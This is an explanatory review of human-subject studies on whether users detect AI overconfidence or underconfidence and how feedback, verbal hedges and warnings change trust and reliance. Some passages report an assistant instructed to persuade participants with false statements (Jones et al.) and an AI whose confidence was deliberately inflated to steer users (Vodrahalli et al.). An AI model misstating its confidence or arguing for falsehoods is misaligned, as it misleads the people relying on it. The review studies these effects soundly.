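Li and Steyvers' AIs behaved the same way throughout. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when an AI misleads users for a short time and then returns to normal. Participants saw 60 invented questions that nobody could answer from knowledge, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

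In the control group, the AI behaved normally throughout. It was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores of 45% to 85% on right answers and 20% to 55% on wrong ones. Two other groups saw ten normal questions, then five misleading ones, then 45 more normal ones. On the five misleading questions, one group saw wrong answers with scores of 70% to 100%, and the other saw right answers with scores of 10% to 40%.

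Participants who saw the confident errors bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. In an analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors, bets fell by 1.4 cents. Hesitant right answers also lowered bets significantly, but by much less.

A period of underconfidence from the AI reduced users' earnings nearly as much as a period of overconfidence, although it changed their bets less. After the misleading questions, participants gained 4.0 cents per question if they had seen high-confidence errors and 4.2 cents if they had seen low-confidence correct answers, while the control group gained 5.2 cents.

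Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI, but a small bet more directly shows that people are unsure how to read the AI's scores. Participants could also bet that the AI was wrong, so someone who had worked out that its most confident answers were false should have bet ten cents against them.

Other groups saw between one and nine confident errors. The bets and judgements below come from the last 20 questions, long after the errors had stopped. The earnings cover every question from the 19th onwards.

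| Confident errors | Average bet | Correct judgements | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

With only 27 to 39 people per group, the results are uneven. The effect of a single error on bets was not statistically significant. Participants who had seen five errors eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group, but they still bet less. At that stage, most of their lost earnings came from betting cautiously rather than misjudging the answers.

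This caution was reasonable. With Dhuliawala and colleagues' settings, participants would see two or three answers marked 70% or higher in the first ten questions, all of them right. Five confident errors would then lower the accuracy of these high-confidence answers to about a third, and after the remaining 45 questions it would have risen only to about 74%. A user who gave every case equal weight would therefore regain trust slowly, which would be a mistake only if the user had reason to think the AI had been repaired.

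The "normal" AI in this experiment was also miscalibrated. Its confidence averaged 57% although it was right 70% of the time, and every answer it gave with confidence above 55% was right. The confident errors broke this pattern, which probably made them more shocking than the same errors would be from an AI that had always made a few.

Another test mixed trivia and mathematics questions, with the AI's confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other. People learned to some extent where the AI was unreliable, but they also trusted it less overall. If an AI is overconfident on only one kind of question, as real models can be, feedback may therefore lead users to doubt its good answers to other kinds.

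### When users can check the answers

In some tasks, users can see for themselves whether the AI is right and need feedback mainly to know how well they are doing. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues) report different results from the same experiment on such a task, with 130 people. In each of ten rounds, participants had 15 seconds to check 15 pictures that an AI had labelled as cats or dogs, about three of them wrongly. Participants started with a $10 bonus, lost 25 cents for every picture still wrongly labelled at the end of a round, and saw their results after each round.

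Alarcon and colleagues gave half the participants an AI that was highly confident whether it was right or wrong, and the other half a "calibrated" one whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely. A green border around a picture meant the AI was at least 80% confident, and a yellow one meant it was less confident. Participants did better with the calibrated AI, and their ratings of its performance and their willingness to rely on it rose over time.

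Meyers and colleagues analysed what the participants wrote afterwards about the AI and their own strategy. Users of the calibrated AI remarked at least four times as often that the AI was accurate when it was confident. One wrote that "the yellow was wrong 95% of the time". Another had been losing bonus money before deciding to check only the pictures with yellow borders. Users of the always-confident AI more often described checking every picture by hand, and more often expressed distrust and disappointment.

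These comments are some of the best evidence that people notice whether confidence is informative, because nobody asked them about calibration. But Meyers and colleagues don't give the number of comments behind each comparison, so some of the large ratios may come from only a few people. Their list of themes also has no category for remarks that the AI was too confident. Users of the always-confident AI evidently noticed that something was wrong, but the analysis doesn't show how many identified overconfidence as the problem.

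They might technically have been right not to. A green border meant that the AI was at least 80% confident, and the always-confident AI, with three errors in 15 pictures, was right about 80% of the time. Its borders were therefore nearly accurate, but they didn't help people find the errors. As in Li and Steyvers' experiment, the calibrated AI's main advantage was discrimination, meaning that its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

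In *Are you sure about that?*, a newer experiment by Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), each participant worked with several AIs that differed in both accuracy and confidence. In most comparisons, people rated AIs with high confidence and low accuracy as less trustworthy, and worked more slowly and less accurately with them. Seeing several AIs may make such differences easier to notice, but most people who use a single assistant at work have no such comparison. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, describe earlier research in which people's ratings of how well they understood an AI depended on whether they had used the calibrated or the always-confident one first.

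### Feedback that changed little

Feedback doesn't always help people tell a well-calibrated AI from a miscalibrated one. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay their loans. Each person saw 20 cases, learned the outcome after each one, and then had to recall the forecast and the outcome before rating their trust in the AI.

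Some participants saw forecasts from an uncalibrated AI, with an ECE of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans. Others saw a corrected version, with an ECE below 0.01. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions or change significantly from the first case to the last. But participants gave the lowest ratings to a version for which the researchers had chosen the outcomes at random. After twenty outcomes, participants could apparently recognize worthless forecasts but not a calibration error of six to nine percentage points, which even an ideal observer would struggle to detect in so few cases.

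A participant's trust rating may also not reflect what they have learned. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Students would have been right about 81% of the time on their own, so they should have followed the 90% aid and ignored the 70% aid. The aids showed no confidence scores, so this experiment is about learning an aid's accuracy rather than its calibration. All students received feedback in 80 training trials, and half continued to receive it in the next 200.

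Continued feedback made students follow their aid more, and with the better aid their accuracy rose from roughly 84% to 89%. (These percentages are converted from the sensitivity scores that Wiczorek and Meyer report.) With the worse aid, students were right about 79% of the time whether or not they got feedback, slightly less often than without an aid, so feedback didn't teach them to ignore the aid. Feedback also had no significant effect on students' trust in either aid.

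### Correcting for a bias without being able to name it

Psychologists distinguish implicit learning, which shows up in what people do, from explicit knowledge, which they can put into words. A cook may learn to take cakes out of an oven five minutes early without concluding that the thermostat is wrong. Li and Steyvers measured only implicit learning, so someone who had learned the right cut-off could have done very well without thinking of the AI as overconfident.

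A participant who understood the overconfident AI perfectly might still have hesitated to call it overconfident, because its confidence was too high when it stated 60% and too low when it stated 80%. It was overconfident on average, but the average was of no use in the task.

The photo task had the opposite result. Most participants who received the aids could name the AI's bias but didn't give significantly better final answers, so people can name a bias without correcting for it.

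The difference matters most when circumstances change. A user who knows that an AI is overconfident can warn a colleague or check whether the problem remains after an update, while someone who has only learned a cut-off may keep applying it to new questions where it doesn't fit. Li and Steyvers' experiment could test this with two additions. After the last trial, participants would estimate the AI's accuracy at each score, then move to a second task in which the same AI had a different bias. If being able to describe a bias helps, participants who described the first one accurately should adjust faster.

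## Language models that express confidence in words

Li and Steyvers' participants saw a confidence number beside every answer and learned a moment later whether the answer was right. People who ask a chatbot a question usually get neither, so they have to judge its confidence from phrases such as "I think" or "definitely", the length of the explanation and how fluently it reads.

Calibration is harder to define for words than for numbers because readers interpret the words differently. Suppose an assistant writes "almost certainly" in answers that are right 80% of the time. The assistant is badly overconfident to a reader who takes the phrase to mean 95%, but only slightly overconfident to another who takes it to mean 85%. By the sample-size formula used for the photo task, the first reader needs fewer than 30 cases with feedback for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, while the second needs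 about 430.

Chatbot users also get less feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The results of advice about money, diet or careers come late and depend on many other things. Users also ask about many subjects, and a model's miscalibration can vary by subject. Someone who learns the results of 30 answers on six subjects has only about five results per subject.

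Earlier language models tended to sound sure. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises several tests of this. In 2023, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju found that models' stated confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Two people who ask the same question may therefore see different amounts of uncertainty in the answers if one sounds more anxious.

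### What the model's probabilities indicate and what readers believe

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next words. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the model's internal confidence in an answer, which readers never see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with what readers believed. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the letter the model chose, relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

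The 301 participants each read 40 answers and estimated the chance that every answer was right. The multiple-choice answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and the trivia answers from GPT-4o mini, all now old models. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' internal confidence would be spread fairly evenly from low to high. This made the questions harder than usual, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

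In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table compares their estimates with the models' internal confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would give 50%. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Model and measure | Internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
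|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 78% | 59% | 69% |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of this information reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, the models' internal confidence was too high and the readers' estimates were higher still. On the trivia questions, GPT-4o mini and the readers had similar expected calibration errors, but GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident, while at least half of the readers' error came from overconfidence.

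Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations might convey too much confidence. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model that has already produced an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it. The experiments tested neither idea. They also can't show how much of the readers' error came from the wording rather than from their own expectations of AI.

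### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. Another 179 people read them. Each step up in confidence raised readers' estimates, whichever model wrote the text.

Longer explanations also raised readers' estimates, but they didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the confidence phrase. Readers' discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest.

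Each question appeared about equally often with each confidence phrase, so answers with "I am sure" were about as likely to be right as answers with "I am not sure". Readers still relied on the phrases. They got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn that the phrases were uninformative. Their behaviour fits the presumption of calibration that Sah and colleagues described for human advisers.

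Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it did. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" up to 65% internal confidence, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. In the matched ratings, the difference in ECE between readers and the model was 71% smaller for GPT-3.5 and 48% smaller for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o mini, the readers' ECE fell below the model's. The difference in discrimination shrank by 35% to 65%.

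These figures are probably too favourable, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE was 0.203 and their discrimination was 65%. On those averages, matching the wording to the model's internal confidence would close a little under 40% of each gap. No participant used an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence throughout, so it is also unknown whether people would rely on the phrases more with practice.

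Readers may have reacted to more than the phrases. The prompts asked the models to explain why they were not sure, and one of GPT-3.5's explanations ended by recommending a different answer. Steyvers and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 81 people, in which the models reworded their default explanations to sound more or less sure. The results were similar, so the wording itself probably matters.

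Matched wording helped participants tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Noticing that an assistant is always wrong

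Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from a run of bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how many people changed their answer.

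In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students got no feedback.

| Assistant's earlier record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Jones and colleagues ran these experiments at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. In a third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also varied whether the assistant held a conversation or gave a static one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. This time, the final question was one the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong option.

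| Format | Feedback | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the assistant's record strongly affected how many people switched. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant, but its margin of error is about 20 points, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in how much a good record increased switching.

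The design made the assistant's record unusually hard to notice without feedback. Participants had answered all of the first four questions confidently, two correctly and two wrongly, so an assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with them twice. Participants without feedback therefore couldn't use agreement, their main evidence, to tell the two assistants apart. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why their results differ from those of Pescetelli and Yeung, whose participants could learn something about advisers without feedback. In everyday use, people who feel sure are probably right more often than they were on these questions, so an assistant that was always wrong would disagree with them more.

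Participants could still judge the arguments, and did so with some success. When the assistant argued for a right answer in the third experiment's conversations without feedback, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 48% when it argued for a wrong one. This difference arose in the first four conversations, but people who had resisted false arguments in those conversations were no more sceptical in the fifth. With hints, people accepted right and wrong answers about equally often.

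People can also notice that an assistant has a poor record and still follow it. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they switched to either assistant's answer equally often. In the first experiment, where feedback showed students the assistant's record, the ratings were 5.6 for the always-wrong assistant and 3.0 for the always-right one, yet 61% still switched to the answer of an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. Those students were only about 21% confident in their own answers to the final question, so they had little reason to keep them.

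Jones and colleagues didn't measure or vary how much confidence the assistant expressed, so their experiments test whether people notice a poor record rather than miscalibration. Noticing miscalibration requires more, since someone who can't tell that an assistant has been wrong four times also can't tell that it has been wrong more often than its wording implied. The assistant was also following instructions to persuade people, using false statements if necessary, so people might find honest mistakes easier or harder to spot.

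In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 or another participant played the adviser, and everyone got feedback. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human. GPT-5's typical message was about four times as long as a human's, and GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Length may partly explain why more people switched to GPT-5's answer, as Steyvers and colleagues' results would suggest, but GPT-5 was probably also better at answering the questions. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it only when feedback reveals errors.

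In the small study *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They said that explanations, sources and inconsistencies influenced how much they relied on it. Inconsistencies can reveal an error without any feedback, but participants' final answers still agreed with ChatGPT in nine of the 13 cases where its first answer was wrong.

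### Hedges, highlighted words and general warnings

An assistant could help users by expressing doubt where it is likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment, which *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises. When an answer was wrong, people relied on it less if it began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty was less effective. Phrases that convey similar doubt can therefore affect people differently, which is another difficulty in calibrating words.

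Lower reliance on wrong answers is useful only if people continue to follow the right ones. An assistant that hedged every answer might reduce both. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini that were right on four and wrong on four. One group saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw the model's uncertainty, displayed in one of these ways:

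- as a single score for the whole answer
- as a score for each step of the reasoning, in a diagram
- as red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

The shading made people agree with the AI more, though half its answers were wrong. The other two displays didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a score for each step also used web searches and links less to check facts. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

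The shading may have misled people because it shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. A word's probability depends partly on how many other words would have done as well. A model may split probability between "begins" and "starts" even if it would state the same fact nearly every time, and it may give a high probability to every word of a false claim. When an answer has little shading, readers may assume that the unshaded parts have been checked.

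Villavicencio and colleagues also did not correct the scores, which they note often remain too confident when the answer is wrong. This reflects what current methods give users, but it makes the results harder to explain, because people may have ignored good information or followed bad information. The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty, so something other than the level of detail may have changed people's behaviour.

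Many chatbots instead show a general warning that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 500 people received more structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions. The information reduced their trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but didn't make them more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining that confidence.

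A warning such as "This assistant makes mistakes" gives users much less information than a calibration statement, because it is true of both well-calibrated and overconfident AIs. It gives users no reason to doubt a firmly worded answer more than a hesitant one, so they can apply it only by trusting every answer less.

### Comparing words with numbers, and testing experts

Researchers don't yet know whether people notice miscalibration more easily when confidence is expressed in words or in numbers. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Three of them varied the AI's confidence, all using simulated AI systems, but none of the three directly compared verbal with numerical confidence. Twenty-four of the 33 studies measured trust only by asking people about it, not by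 observing their behavior.

The count of three includes only what the review's search found. Abramson and colleagues searched for phrases such as "trust measurement" together with terms from interface design, so they would miss experiments that measured belief or accuracy. In January 2025, UC Irvine (2025) announced that *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published work by Steyvers and colleagues. That work falls within the review's dates but doesn't match the description of any of the three. It and Jones and colleagues' conversations both used text from real language models, so the concern about simulated systems applies less to them.

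A fair comparison would show two groups the same answers, with confidence given as a percentage to one group and as a phrase to the other. The experimenter would first need to ask each participant what percentage each phrase means to them. Otherwise, one group might read "almost certain" as 95% while the other saw 90%. If the AI was overconfident, the group given phrases would then face a larger gap between confidence and accuracy, and might notice it more often for that reason alone. After feedback on a few dozen cases, both groups would estimate the AI's accuracy at each percentage or phrase.

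Steyvers et al. and Jones et al. tested students and members of the public, so professionals such as doctors may respond differently. In Steyvers et al.'s study, people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it. In Jones et al.'s experiments, people who rated their expertise higher gave more accurate answers at first but were no harder to persuade.

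These self-ratings are weak evidence about clinicians, who know far more and can check more of the answers. Clinicians should need fewer cases to notice miscalibration without feedback, and they also learn some outcomes later, for example from a biopsy. But they are most likely to consult an AI on cases they can't settle themselves, where their own judgement is least useful as a check. An experimenter could test whether clinicians notice miscalibration by giving them the same diagnoses in calibrated or overconfident wording, including such difficult cases, and asking how often they expect the firmly worded answers to be right.

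## What users do once they know

Given a calibration statement, feedback and accuracy totals, about three-quarters of Li and colleagues' participants recognized that their AI was overconfident or underconfident. They then judged thirty more photos without feedback, and their final answers were hardly more accurate than those of people who had received no aids.

### Less trust, but no better answers

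The accuracy gain in this table is the accuracy of users' final answers minus that of the answers they gave before seeing the AI's, in percentage points.

| AI | Aids | Trust in its predictions (1–7) | Misuse | Disuse | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | No | 5.0 | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| Underconfident | Yes | 4.4 | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 |
| Well-calibrated | No | 5.2 | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
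| Well-calibrated | Yes | 5.0 | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| Overconfident | No | 5.2 | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |
| Overconfident | Yes | 4.4 | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 |

Miscalibration reduced users' accuracy by about five points, with or without the aids. The aids raised users' accuracy gains by less than one point for each AI, and none of these increases was statistically significant. For the overconfident AI, the increase was 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about three points, so the aids may have recovered anywhere from none to most of the accuracy lost to overconfidence.

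The aids had a much clearer effect on trust. With them, users of the overconfident AI had less trust in its predictions (4.4 rather than 5.2), its confidence scores (4.2 rather than 4.9) and its overall capability (4.2 rather than 5.2). Trust in the underconfident AI also fell by about 0.6 points on all three scales. Both AIs were still right 70% of the time. The aids did not significantly change trust in the well-calibrated AI.

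Among people without aids, trust was almost the same for all three AIs, but reliance differed greatly. The adoption rate was 69.6% for users of the overconfident AI and 40.5% for users of the underconfident one. A designer who measured only trust would have missed the effect of the confidence scores on reliance.

### Counting the switches

The 73% disuse rate seems to include photos on which users had agreed with the AI from the start, so it may not mean that they ignored most of its good advice. Readers can check this against the accuracy gains.

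1. In each group, 42 people judged 30 photos, which makes 1,260 answers. The AI was right on 882 of them.
2. Users were right about 65% of the time on their own, so they would have started with a wrong answer on about 308 of those 882.
3. Suppose disuse covered only these 308 cases. Without aids, users of the well-calibrated AI would then have switched to a right answer in 27% of them, or 83 times. But their accuracy gain of 11.9 points amounts to 150 extra right answers, so this reading is impossible.
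4. If disuse covers all 882 cases, 27% is 238 helpful switches. Subtracting 88 harmful switches leaves the 150 extra right answers.

The second reading also fits the decimals, since all six disuse rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 882. The reported percentages therefore give the number of helpful switches in each group. If users who changed an answer always changed it to the AI's, the accuracy gain then gives the number of harmful switches.

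| AI | Aids | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | No | 147 | 65 | 82 |
| Underconfident | Yes | 174 | 86 | 88 |
| Well-calibrated | No | 238 | 88 | 150 |
| Well-calibrated | Yes | 241 | 83 | 158 |
| Overconfident | No | 236 | 145 | 91 |
| Overconfident | Yes | 173 | 72 | 101 |

With the overconfident AI, the aids cut harmful switches from 145 to 72. They also cut helpful switches by 63, so the net gain was only ten right answers out of 1,260.

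Users with aids missed more good advice than the rise in disuse from 73.2% to 80.4% suggests. In the roughly 308 cases where the AI could have corrected a mistake, they failed to take its answer about 44% of the time, compared with about 23% for users without aids.

The misuse rate seems to have a different denominator from the disuse rate, namely the number of switches. In all six groups, the reported misuse rate is within four points of the share of switches that were harmful. For the overconfident AI, for example, that share was 38% without aids and 29% with them, compared with reported misuse of 41.3% and 31.6%. This would explain why the underconfident and well-calibrated AIs have similar misuse rates without aids, although one led to 65 harmful switches and the other to 88. Misuse and disuse rates are therefore not on the same scale, and the difference between them is not meaningful.

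Li and colleagues also report a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. They found that changes in reliance fully explained the effect of miscalibration on accuracy. This finding adds little, since an AI that only gives advice can hardly affect the accuracy of someone's final answers except by leading them to switch answers.

### The discount an informed user should apply

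A user who knows that an AI is overconfident should adjust its confidence scores and compare them with their own accuracy, rather than simply follow it less. Suppose the AI's scores are always ten points too high and the user is right 65% of the time. The user should switch to the AI's answer when it shows 85% confidence, which really means 75%, but not when it shows 70%, which means 60%.

The table shows what happens when the two disagree, under the same assumptions as the earlier agreement calculations.

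| Score shown | Score after the discount | AI right, if they disagree | User right, if they disagree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 56% | 35% | Switch |
| 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% | Switch |
| 75% | 65% | 44% | 44% | Either |
| 70% | 60% | 39% | 48% | Keep own answer |

The correction matters most for confidence scores between 65% and 75%, where a user who took the score at face value would switch to the AI's answer and an informed user wouldn't. Above 75%, both should switch. In practice, the user's own chance of being right also varies, so someone who recognises the Golden Gate Bridge should keep "San Francisco" even if the AI is 95% sure of Chicago.

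This advice works only if the AI's scores are higher on photos it is more likely to get right. If the AI is right 70% of the time whatever score it displays, the user should ignore the scores and switch to its answer whenever their own chance of being right is below 70%. The answer marked 70% would be worth following after all.

Li and colleagues do not establish which case applied, because only the first version of their paper describes scores that tracked the AI's accuracy.

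The switches fit the first version better. Compared with the well-calibrated AI, the overconfident one led to 57 more harmful switches but no additional helpful ones, while the underconfident one led to 91 fewer helpful switches and only 23 fewer harmful ones. This would happen if wrong answers tended to have scores just below the level at which people switch, and right answers just above it. The evidence is indirect, and users may also have found the AI's right answers more convincing once they looked at the photo again.

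If the scores were informative, users who subtracted ten points would have had the same information as users of the well-calibrated AI and should have gained about as much. With aids, they gained 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for users of the well-calibrated AI.

### Why distrust spread to good advice

Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by the social rules they apply to each other. An overconfident colleague can seem arrogant, and an underconfident one can seem unskilled or unmotivated, so both lose trust. In the groups with aids, people who trusted the AI's confidence less also trusted its predictions less (a correlation of 0.65), and people who trusted its predictions less had higher disuse (0.35). These correlations can't show that distrust of the AI's confidence caused distrust of its predictions, and the survey didn't ask whether the AI seemed arrogant or unskilled.

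The results for the overconfident AI have a simpler possible explanation. People without aids who believed its confidence scores would have thought it was right 80% of the time. People with aids could see from the accuracy totals that it was right only 70% of the time, so they had good reason to trust its predictions less, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

They may also have overcorrected, since the example in the calibration statement had a gap of 20 points, twice the real one. Taking 20 points off every score would have lowered the average from 80% to 60%, the average the underconfident AI displayed. They behaved much like users of the underconfident AI without aids, making 173 helpful switches and 72 harmful ones, compared with 147 and 65.

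Neither explanation fits the underconfident AI. Its users should have been pleasantly surprised to learn that it was right 70% of the time when its scores averaged 60%, and adding points to its scores should have led them to follow it much more. But they trusted its predictions less, and their adoption rate rose only from 40.5% to 44.9%, which was not significant. Users therefore seem likely to have some general distrust of an AI described as faulty, whether or not the reason is social.

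An exact correction might work better than a label. An experimenter could tell one group that the AI is overconfident and tell another, with a worked example, that its scores are ten points too high. If the second group followed high scores and rejected low ones, the problem would be that people don't know how to act on the word "overconfident". Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for much larger biases over 50 trials, but they had feedback on every trial and no answers of their own to use instead.

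### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that an overconfident AI can also improve people's decisions. Participants answered two-option questions by moving a pointer along a scale, with certainty at each end and "unsure" in the middle. They then saw the AI's advice as a marker on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The questions were about periods of painting, photos of cities, sarcasm in online comments, and incomes.

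The "AI" was the average response of earlier participants. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. Participants knew its approximate accuracy but received no feedback on individual answers.

Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected several thousand responses and found that people changed their answer or their confidence only about half the time. They trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much. They then used this model of human behaviour to find the change in the AI's confidence that should make people's final answers most accurate. If *c* is the AI's original confidence in the answer it recommends and *c*′ is the confidence on the screen, the change has the form

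$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'}=\alpha\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}+\beta$$

The number *β* raises every score, and *α* controls how quickly the displayed confidence grows with the original. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.54, a score of 60% becomes 72%, 70% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 94%. The recommended answer and the order of the scores stay the same, so discrimination is unchanged and only calibration gets worse.

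In the main test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the AI's original confidence or an exaggerated version. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2022), puts the improvements at about 2 to 6 percentage points. In a second test with British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was significant when the researchers combined the results from both countries (p = 0.009).

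Stanford HAI explains that people often changed their response when the AI gave advice with 80% or 90% confidence, but tended to ignore advice at 60% or 70%. The AI was usually more accurate than they were, so exaggerating its confidence led them to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. Ignoring it would have been sensible if they had been as reliable as the AI and more confident.

### Why both results can hold

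Whether extra switching helps depends on how much better the AI is than the user. The next table covers both experiments, under the earlier assumption of independent errors. The last column shows the net gain in right answers if users switched in 100 more randomly chosen cases where they disagreed with the AI.

| Task | AI right | Users right alone | Net gain per 100 extra switches |
|---|---|---|---|
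| Paintings | 90% | 64% | 67 |
| Cities, two options | 87% | 71% | 47 |
| Incomes | 78% | 70% | 20 |
| Sarcasm | 78% | 73% | 14 |
| Li and colleagues' photo task | 70% | 65% | 10 |

The figures for the first four tasks are probably too high, because advice averaged from other people's answers is likely to share participants' mistakes. The order still makes sense, and Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger improvements for paintings and cities than for the other two tasks. In a simulation, they predicted that exaggeration would add 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

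In the photo task, users had little to gain from switching to the AI's answer more often. Without aids, users of the well-calibrated AI already accepted its answer in about three-quarters of the cases where it could correct them, so overconfidence mainly led users to accept bad advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted their exaggeration of the AI's confidence to people's behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues simply shifted the average confidence by ten points.

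The benefit may not last. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behaviour stays the same, but they acknowledge that users may adapt to a changed AI. Li and Steyvers' participants adapted to overconfidence when they had feedback. If users learn to discount an exaggerating AI's scores, the improvement should disappear. If they react as users did in the photo task, they may also reject good advice.

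### The objection that it misleads users

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that the AI in their experiments can mislead users. They write that their methods aren't currently suitable for practical use and that they aimed to show why designers should take human behaviour into account. Zou told Stanford HAI that some mistakes are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision. He argues that even a well-calibrated AI can't prevent bad outcomes if people ignore its vague advice.

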